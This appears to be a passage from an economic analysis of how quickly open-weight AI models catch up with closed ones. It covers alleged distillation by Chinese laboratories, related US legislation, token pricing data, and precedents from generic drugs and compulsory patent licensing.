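Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, because its questions are available. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models do worse on private tests. But private tests can also mislead. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

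The size of the lead also depends on when it is measured, because it grows whenever a closed laboratory releases a much better model and shrinks when an open model follows. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of whether open models would reproduce those jumps. Epoch AI's October estimate is longer, which might reflect the jumps or only a different set of tests.

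It is hard to say which way the lead is moving. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3.5 months to four, but that change is well inside the margin of error, and the two figures come from different calculations. AISI found that the lead narrowed in cyber, while threshold matching suggests that it widened overall. Just Security reported that Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large laboratories, testified that the American lead over foreign models had fallen from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. His figures compare countries, and his group's members want help against copying. I put most weight on the range of four to ten months and very little on any trend.

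### The lead inside the laboratory

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a laboratory finishes a model in January, releases it in April after internal testing and use, and sees an open model match it in August, its public lead is four months, although it was ahead for seven.

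A model brings in no sales before its release, so holding it back does not directly help repay the training run. But the laboratory can use it as a better tool for building the next model, and rivals cannot train on its answers. Open developers also hold weights back, but sometimes only briefly, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

### How rivals catch up

A follower can learn some of what it needs from the papers that laboratories publish. A paper that explains which method worked saves the follower from trying the ones that failed. It can also learn by hiring a competitor's staff. California, where several of the largest laboratories are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who move are not allowed to take files, but they still know which experiments failed.

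A well-funded newcomer can also reach the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computing as GPT-5. Developers that follow the leaders can use much less. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 about six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated computing, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

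Distillation is the remaining route and the most disputed. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This provides worked examples that would have been expensive to write by hand. The developer still has to build a capable model first, and that model can learn only what the answers contain. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions.

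A closed model's answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. A rival that collected 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would pay $240,000. Answers ten times as long would cost $2.4 million, still a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through 16 million exchanges. It said this breached its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. In the same month, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that people at DeepSeek had found ways around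 its access limits and collected its models' output for training, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

The American government took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of large-scale distillation campaigns. SC Media reported that China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. In July the administration accused Moonshot, and in September three American security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

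Views differ on how much distillation explains the Chinese laboratories' progress. Representative Pat Harrigan told CyberScoop, for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), that it lets rivals stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the spending. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington overrates the effect. Fedasiuk writes that distillation helped Chinese laboratories get started on reasoning, but that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating groups of agents. Fedasiuk concludes that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

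Fedasiuk's view fits the public evidence better, but that evidence is limited. Anthropic counted the requests from the accounts, but nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much the answers improved their models. A proper test would train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the scores.

### What the law offers

A developer's most obvious claim is for breach of contract, but a laboratory that buys answers from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. An American judgment is also hard to collect from a company in Beijing.

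Trade secret law is a poor fit too, because the developer sells its model's answers to the public, so they are hardly secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, which gives a developer an argument when a rival has used false accounts. But the developer would still have to show that particular answers gave the rival a particular ability, which is the main difficulty according to Huxiu.

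The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information does not break the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on a closed model's answers therefore probably does not break the act. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is easier to prosecute, if prosecutors can reach them. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) judges these two statutes probably insufficient.

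The government's position is also awkward. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted articles was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. The security agencies issued their warning about distillation the following week. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot consistently defend that training while objecting to distillation. The fraud is a real difference, because no newspaper accuses OpenAI of opening thousands of false accounts. But it is a reason to punish the deception, not to forbid learning from answers obtained honestly. Fedasiuk draws the same distinction.

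### The bills in Congress

No federal statute deals specifically with distillation. The bill that has advanced furthest is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks", publish their names and open them to sanctions. The first names could appear within 210 days of enactment, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*.

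The bill defines an attack as querying a closed American model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. A version that went to the House Rules Committee in June as a proposed amendment adds that training in line with the owner's terms is a legitimate research method. Maldonado criticises the reliance on terms of service because a developer could turn ordinary research into an offence by forbidding it in its own terms.

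The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again.

Two other bills rely on cooperation instead of punishment. The first, introduced on 23 July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members, would let laboratories share information about distillation and other security threats, according to Schiff's office. The second, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides announced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-weight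 development depends on. The guidance could help smaller developers that lack Anthropic's means of detecting false accounts.

### Paying back a training run

A developer with a shorter lead has less time to recover its training costs. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and its profits end on the day an open model matches it. To break even, the developer needs an average monthly gross profit (sales less the cost of serving customers) of $2 billion divided by the lead in months.

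| Lead | Gross profit needed each month |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $667 million |
| 4 months | $500 million |
| 7 months | $286 million |
| 10 months | $200 million |
| 20 months | $100 million |

Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 averaged about $2.7 billion a month across all its models. A company of that size could conceivably make a gross profit of $500 million a month on one model, but most others could not. If sales take time to build and monthly profit rises steadily from zero over a four-month lead, it has to reach $1 billion by the end to average $500 million.

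An extra month is worth most when the lead is short. Going from four months to five cuts the required monthly profit by $100 million, while going from 19 to 20 cuts it by about $5 million. If a law against distillation extended a four-month lead to six months, the developer would need a third less profit each month. That is the commercial case for the bills, but it depends on how much distillation shortens the lead, which is unsettled.

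A closed model usually keeps earning money after an open model matches it on public tests, however. The open model may still do worse on a customer's own work, as the larger gap on private tests suggests. A company that has built its software around one model has to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and get approval from its security staff before it can switch. Some customers will not use a Chinese open model at any price. By the time an open model catches up, the closed model's developer is often selling the same customers a newer version.

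Other customers leave a closed model before an open one matches it, partly because they never needed the best model and partly because of price. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the cost at $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

Suppose the invented model earns $300 million in profit a month, and an open model matches it after four months, when it has earned $1.2 billion. If the closed model then keeps half its monthly profit, it recovers the remaining $800 million in a little over five more months. If it keeps a tenth, that takes 27 more months, and few customers will still be paying for a model that old.

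## What copies do to prices and revenue

Once an open model matches a closed one, the closed model's revenue depends on how far its price falls and how many customers leave. Generic drugs are a natural starting point because drug companies have lost exclusivity many times and economists have tracked what happened to their prices.

### How a generic drug enters the market

Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, generic manufacturers in the United States have not had to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. A manufacturer instead shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that patients absorb it in much the same way. It can apply before the brand company's patents expire by arguing that the patents are invalid or don't cover its version. The first company to challenge the patents this way generally gets 180 days before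 the FDA approves other challengers, so a drug may have one generic seller for six months and several soon afterwards. Once a generic is on sale, pharmacists can usually use it to fill prescriptions for the brand.

In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), FDA economists Ryan Conrad and Randall Lutter studied drugs whose first generic arrived between 2015 and 2017, comparing the generic price with what the brand had cost before generic competition. They used two sets of prices because wholesalers' invoices leave out some later discounts that manufacturers include in the average prices they report to the government.

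| Generic manufacturers | Discount from earlier brand price, reported averages | Discount from earlier brand price, invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 31% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% |
| 6 or more | over 95% | over 95% |

A single generic seller has little reason to price far below the brand, while competition among six sellers pushes the price down nearly to the cost of making the pills. The study does not isolate the effect of each extra seller, because drugs with large sales attract more manufacturers and may also differ in other ways.

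Companies that host open models compete much as generic drug manufacturers do. In September 2025, 16 companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 in five places, all at the same price. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounted for about 5% of the variation in price.

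AI prices are unlikely to fall by 95% just because more hosts arrive. Pills cost very little to make, but a host has to pay for the computing behind every answer. In the invented example, competition cuts the price from $5 to the running cost of $1, a fall of 80%, and adding more hosts would not lower it further.

A generic drug contains the same active compound as the brand it replaces, and two hosts of DeepSeek-V3 likewise sell the same model. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 are different models, even when they get the same test score. Competition between an open and a closed model is therefore more like competition between two patented drugs for the same illness, where a doctor has to decide whether the second would suit the patient.

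### How brand companies delay copies

Brand companies can patent small changes to a drug. AstraZeneca launched Nexium in 2001, as the patent on its heartburn drug Prilosec was ending. Nexium contains one of the two mirror-image forms of the molecule in Prilosec and had its own patents. Pharmacists could not automatically replace Nexium with generic Prilosec, so patients who had switched kept paying the brand price. A company can also take out many patents on one product. The main patent on AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira expired in 2016, but the company held more than a hundred others, and competing versions did not reach American patients until 2023, over four years after they reached Europe.

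AI developers also launch successors as rivals catch up, but patents and pharmacy rules don't help a successor to a closed model. Customers will pay more for it only if they think it is better than the free alternative. A developer can force customers to move by retiring its old model, but they can switch to an open model as easily as to the new closed one.

Some brand-name drug companies have paid a generic manufacturer to drop its patent challenge and stay out of the market for a time. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2010 that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that they can break antitrust law. No similar deal between AI developers is publicly known. One would be hard to arrange, because the developer would have to pay every laboratory that could release a matching model, including those in China.

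A third tactic does have a counterpart. A brand company sometimes sells an unbranded version of its own drug at a lower price to keep some customers who would otherwise leave. Closed developers do something similar with small, cheap models. The cloud company Vercel publishes monthly figures on the requests its gateway passes from customers' applications to many models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 85% of the volume OpenAI added in July 2026 went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. As a result, the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Anthropic has no model that cheap, so a customer who wants the lowest prices has to leave.

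### The estimate of $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when it handled just under 1% of the paid market for running models. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. Depending on how prices were averaged, they cost about six times as much as open models or about eight times as much ($1.86 against 23 cents per million tokens). Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science questions.

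The researchers then estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to cheaper, better open ones. For each closed model in use each week from June to August, they looked for an open model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. If they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's usage moved to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more.

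Such switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how the researchers chose among several suitable open models. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025 and calculated savings of $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market's size and the lowest and highest savings rates, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

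Nagle and Yue acknowledge that their estimate is only as reliable as the benchmarks it uses. A company that runs a customer service program cares whether the model invents facts, keeps to the required format and behaves the same way every day, and a score on science questions measures none of these. If GPT-4.1 was better at them, its customers weren't wasting the extra money they paid for it. Nagle and Yue describe their figure as the implicit value that customers put on qualities that price and test scores don't capture. On that reading, a large figure shows that those qualities matter a lot to customers, not that customers made a mistake.

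The calculation also ignores the switching costs described earlier, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*. Customers could have made part of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model instead.

Another weakness is extrapolating from under 1% of a market, though it's unclear which way this biases the result. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so other customers may be even less willing to use open ones. But OpenRouter doesn't record use by companies that run open models on their own machines.

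Most of the $24.8 billion would also have been lost revenue for sellers. A customer who pays $0.18 instead of $2.00 gains what OpenAI and its partners lose. Society gains only from the extra use that a lower price brings and from any computing that the cheaper model saves. If all customers had switched, closed developers would have had much less money for the next round of training, and the estimate doesn't include that loss.

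Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models actually saved their users. Without open models, those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 for closed models of at least equal quality. This saving is small, and it does not count any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones.

### Tokens and dollars in 2026

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter then rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. In July 2026 the seven most-used models there were all open-weight, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. But OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money.

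Open models accounted for less than 10% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025. By June, they accounted for 29% of tokens and just under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In August, they accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported an index that put their share of tokens above 70%.

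These shares are enough to work out relative prices. If open models have a share *t* of tokens and a share *s* of spending, the price of an open token relative to a closed one is

(*s* / *t*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*))

In June, open models accounted for a little under 4% of spending and 29% of tokens, and closed models for the rest. If the open share of spending is rounded up to 4%, spending share divided by token share is 0.138 for open models and 1.352 for closed ones. An open token therefore cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as a closed one.

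| Data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | at least 10 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | just over 25% | about 8 to 10 |

Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, so its figures leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate. It also counts only four laboratories as open, those that serve their own open models through the gateway (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). Cheap open models from other developers, such as Qwen, are counted as closed and lower that group's average price, so the true price gap was probably wider.

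Much of the price gap on Vercel's gateway comes from customers who send large amounts of simple work to very cheap models, so the multiple does not measure the discount on comparable models. It fell from ten to six in July mainly because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew a lot of traffic at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the leading closed model on the gateway. According to Mozilla's report, the typical open model costs about a third as much as a comparable closed one.

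Counting tokens also exaggerates the shift. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. At each step, they resend their earlier work to the model, and hosts charge little for text they have already processed and stored. A newly written token costs the user 28 times as much on average as a stored one. A model that rereads a long file a hundred times therefore adds many tokens but little revenue.

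Closed models' use on OpenRouter rose roughly fifteenfold between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, while their share of tokens fell from 69% to 22%. They processed about 3.7 trillion of the 5.4 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the first of those weeks, and about 55 trillion of 250 trillion in the second. Open models accounted for most of the growth in total tokens.

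Neither marketplace represents the whole market. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, said in November that it processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone, more than OpenRouter's entire volume. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measures of open models' use "incredibly imprecise". The marketplaces also exclude subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and large companies' direct contracts with closed developers. The price ratios are probably more reliable than the shares, because open and closed models are sold to the same customers on the same marketplace.

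### Why the money stays with closed models

Customers use closed models for work where mistakes do the most harm. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of coding spending. Back-office agents used 5% of June's tokens but accounted for 14% of spending. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers in July, up from 3.4 times in June, and it still received 65% of spending.

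Test results suggest that part of this premium pays for better work. According to *Mozilla Report*, Carey's summary of Mozilla's report, open models match closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. A later edition of the report found that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks marked by experts, which means that experts would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. A company can easily justify a few dollars of extra token cost if an employee spends an hour repairing each bad answer.

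Integration explains less about customers' choice of model on the gateway than elsewhere, because a Vercel customer can change models by editing one line. In July, three-quarters of the larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their usage between models. When Fable returned after its three-week suspension, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. These teams had no habit of using Fable, so they seem to have chosen it for what it could do. Switching costs probably matter more to companies with direct contracts.

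Trust is the hardest factor to measure. Nagle and Yue list several possibilities: an established company can be sued if something goes wrong, security staff may object to a model from China, and managers are unlikely to lose their jobs for choosing the best-known supplier. Some customers are also misinformed. Nagle told Eastwood that people believe open models expose their private data, when a company can run one on its own servers and send nothing outside. Better information could correct that belief, but it wouldn't change a reasonable preference for a supplier that accepts liability.

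Closed developers seldom change the listed price of a particular model. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 732 price changes on OpenRouter between August and November 2026, 97% of them on open models. Nearly half of the open models changed price at least once, against 6% of the closed ones. Customers still pay less per token because they switch to cheaper models. On Vercel's gateway, the average price fell by 13.6% in July, but would have stayed about level if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell by another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*), for a total fall of about a third in two months.

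Billing data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, show a similar fall outside the marketplaces. Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September. The share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

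Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". The steady list prices count against a strong version of this claim, as does the rise of about 12% in price per token that Vercel recorded at the closed frontier in June. The data fit a weaker version better, in which open models limit what a closed developer can charge for ordinary work. The developer then either sells a cheap model of its own or gives up that work, and charges a premium where open models still fall short.

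That premium is also at risk. The four largest American laboratories took at least 93% of spending on Vercel's gateway throughout the seven months before July, but their share fell to 89% in July. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both less than two months old, accounted for the entire increase in open models' share. Vercel described them as the first open models to take over a meaningful amount of work from closed models.

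### Brand-name drugs after the patent ends

Similarly, generic drugs fill about nine in ten prescriptions in the United States but account for less than a fifth of spending on prescription drugs.

Some of that money goes to brands that have kept their price after generics arrived. *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997), by Richard Frank and David Salkever, studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the 1980s. Competition among the generics lowered their prices, but the brand's price rose slightly. Frank and Salkever's explanation is that price-sensitive customers switch to the generic, while the remaining patients and doctors are loyal to the brand and will pay more for it. The brand company earns more on each pill but sells far fewer.

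But most spending on brand-name drugs goes to medicines that have no generic yet, and those medicines are the better comparison for Claude's revenue in 2026. The customers who pay Anthropic's premium are mostly buying recent models for work that open models still do worse. In July, about 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models added in the previous six months, so customers have little time to become loyal to any one model.

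Loyalty seems to have mattered more in Nagle and Yue's data. Much of the usage they thought customers should have moved was on familiar older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o-mini. A closed developer that stopped releasing better models would have to depend on customers like these. Frank and Salkever's results suggest that it could keep charging them a high price, but this would bring in much less than the revenue that now pays for training.

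## What compulsory licences have done

A compulsory licence allows others to copy an invention before its patent ends. Governments have imposed such licences on German chemical companies, the American telephone monopoly and the makers of HIV drugs. Economists have studied how those licences affected prices and later research.

### The legal forms

The international rules come from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization. TRIPS allows a country's companies to produce foreigners' patented inventions without the owners' consent (Moser and Voena 2009, an early draft of *Compulsory Licensing*).

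Article 31 of the agreement sets the conditions for a compulsory licence. A company must first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable terms, unless there is an emergency or the government wants the invention for public, non-commercial use. The licence cannot be exclusive, must mainly serve the home market, and can end once the reason for it no longer exists. The owner receives "adequate remuneration" and can ask a court or another independent authority to review the decision. A later amendment lets countries with drug factories export drugs made under compulsory licence to countries without them.

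Courts and competition authorities also use licences to undo the effects of an illegal monopoly. A judge may order one after a trial, or the company may accept one in a settlement called a consent decree. Article 31 relaxes some of its conditions in such cases, including the duty to ask the owner first. In wartime, governments have gone further by confiscating enemy companies' patents and licensing them to others.

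Article 31 covers only patents, so a ministry could not use it to obtain a closed model's weights. TRIPS covers trade secrets in a separate article that has no procedure for compulsory licensing. A court could still order a developer to share its weights to correct an antitrust violation.

### German patents after the First World War

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its chemical companies were far behind Germany's. The Trading with the Enemy Act of that year let American companies use enemy-owned patents, and the government later confiscated such patents and licensed them itself. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* reports that the government took 4,706 American patents from German owners and licensed 1,246 of them, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any genuine American company could apply for a licence, on equal terms and for a royalty.

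In the published version of *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) tested whether the licences led Americans to invent more. They compared growth in American patenting between chemical technologies where the government had licensed German patents and those where it had not. Anything that affected the whole industry should have affected both groups alike, so a difference in growth measures the effect of the licences. Using data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, they estimated that licensing increased domestic invention by 20%.

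The German companies that lost their patents also seem to have invented more. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, compared German patenting in fields with and without American licences, and found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase. The war had probably left the licensed fields with poorer prospects than the others, so the true effect may be larger. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the Hoover Institution, gave similar results on two further tests. The increase was 25% among patents whose owners kept renewing them, which are likely to be the more valuable ones. It was 30% when a field's exposure was measured by all the German-owned American patents in it, licensed or not. This second test matters because American companies may have chosen to license patents in fields that were about to grow.

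Competition is the likely explanation. German companies whose patents the Americans had licensed began to patent more in those fields, and more companies started research there. According to the Cato Institute brief, the effect was strongest where there had been little competition before.

But the Germans had lost only their American rights. They could still sell at home and had no particular reason to expect to lose the rights to their next invention. The result suggests that a company may work harder after a rival gains access to its old inventions. It is much weaker evidence that a company would invest as much if it expected rivals to gain access to each new one.

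A patent also leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, struggled to make German dyes even with access to the patents, and hired German chemists after the war.

### The Bell decree of 1956

In the 1950s, the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research by another subsidiary, Bell Labs. Together these companies were known as the Bell System. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up, and the case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree that left the Bell System intact.

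Under the decree, Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they measured innovation by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since new patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that other owners had obtained in the same year and technology class, and that had the same number of citations up to 1949.

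From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited Bell's patents about as often as the comparison patents. They began citing Bell's patents more often in 1955, the year after Bell offered compulsory licensing to settle the case. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. This timing makes it more likely that the licences caused the increase.

In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged licensees 1% to 6% of their sales, so many of them saved only a modest amount. The decree also spared them a negotiation with the largest private company in the world, which probably mattered most to small companies that had no patents to offer in return.

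About 42% of the freed patents were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs, where the study found no increase. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. A competitor could now copy Bell's equipment without paying royalties, but had few customers to sell it to. In other industries, such as electronics and computing, Bell did not control the customers, and the decree kept it from entering those markets.

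Bell itself built less on the patents it had to license, but this decline was smaller than the increase among other companies. Compulsory licensing probably hurt Bell less because it was a regulated monopoly with a limited rate of return. A company that funded its research from the earnings of its latest invention would have had more to lose.

Other studies of what happens when patents lose their force have found both larger and smaller effects. According to Watzinger and colleagues, a study by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that citations to a patent rose by 50% after courts struck it down. But people go to court only over patents that get in their way, so that figure is probably too high for ordinary patents. A study of gene patents found no effect on later research.

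### Medicines

Canada has the longest experience of compulsory licences on drugs. From 1969 a generic manufacturer could get a licence to import a patented medicine as well as to make it. The usual royalty was 4% of the generic's selling price. Canada had granted 613 licences by the time Parliament abolished the system in 1993. A federal commission under the economist Harry Eastman estimated that licensing saved Canadians at least C$211 million in 1983 alone, and found no clear harm to the drug industry's growth in Canada.

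Parliament had begun to restrict the licences in 1987, after brand-name companies promised to raise their research spending in Canada to 10% of their sales there. Spending rose from about 6% of sales in 1988 to over 11% in the mid-1990s, but then fell to about 4% even though the licences never returned, so stronger protection did not secure lasting research in Canada. The episode is poor evidence about research worldwide, because Canada buys only a few per cent of the world's medicines and drug companies choose what to develop with larger markets in mind.

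Thailand issued compulsory licences for the HIV drug efavirenz in late 2006, and for the HIV drug Kaletra and the heart drug Plavix in early 2007, with a royalty of 0.5%. Abbott, which made Kaletra, withdrew its applications to sell new medicines in Thailand. Soon afterwards it offered Kaletra at a lower price in more than 40 low- and middle-income countries. In a 2011 Thai evaluation, Yamabhai and colleagues estimated that licences on seven drugs would give about 84,000 more patients access to them over five years.

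Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz in May 2007. Merck had charged $1.59 a day for each patient and offered a 30% discount, but Indian manufacturers sold the drug for less than 50 cents. Brazil bought from India at first, because its state laboratory could not produce its own version until 2009.

Governments often got a lower price without issuing a licence. Brazil threatened to issue several licences before 2007, and each time the company cut its price. In 2001, when fear of anthrax attacks created sudden demand for Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, the US health secretary raised the possibility of overriding the patent, and Bayer then roughly halved its price. Reed Beall and Randall Kuhn counted 24 episodes between 1995 and mid-2011 in which a government issued a compulsory licence or publicly considered one. Most ended in a lower price, whether through a compulsory licence, a voluntary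 one or a discount. These threats worked because Indian and other generic companies already made the drugs or soon could, so the patent owner knew it might lose the sale entirely.

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the United Nations-backed health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, relies on voluntary licences. It negotiates them with the owners of patents on drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis, then licenses generic companies to supply low- and middle-income countries. Galasso and Schankerman found that licensing to generic companies jumped as soon as a drug entered the pool. The effect on sales was much smaller, because each licence covers a bundle of countries and generic companies often enter only some of them. Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that the pool also led both brand companies and public institutions to run more clinical trials of the drugs in it.

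The evidence on whether compulsory drug licences discourage later research is thin. In 2003, Colleen Chien studied six such licences from the 1980s and 1990s and found no uniform decline in invention by the companies they affected. Chien argued that the risk is greatest when a company can predict the licence and the market matters a great deal to its profits. Most compulsory licences on HIV drugs covered poor countries that provided little of the patent owners' income.

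### United States v. Google

The nearest digital precedent is the U.S. search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, requires Google to share some of its data with "Qualified Competitors" at marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying the extra data.

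Google has to provide a list of the web addresses in its search index, with the dates it first saw and last visited each page and a score for how likely the page is to be spam. It does not have to supply the pages, so competitors still have to collect those themselves, which is a real handicap. *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports the remedies, cites data from the network company Cloudflare that Google's crawler reaches 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's.

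Google must also share, at least twice, the records of users' behaviour it uses to build two of its ranking systems. Competitors can buy Google's search results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a declining share over the following four, so that they have to develop their own technology.

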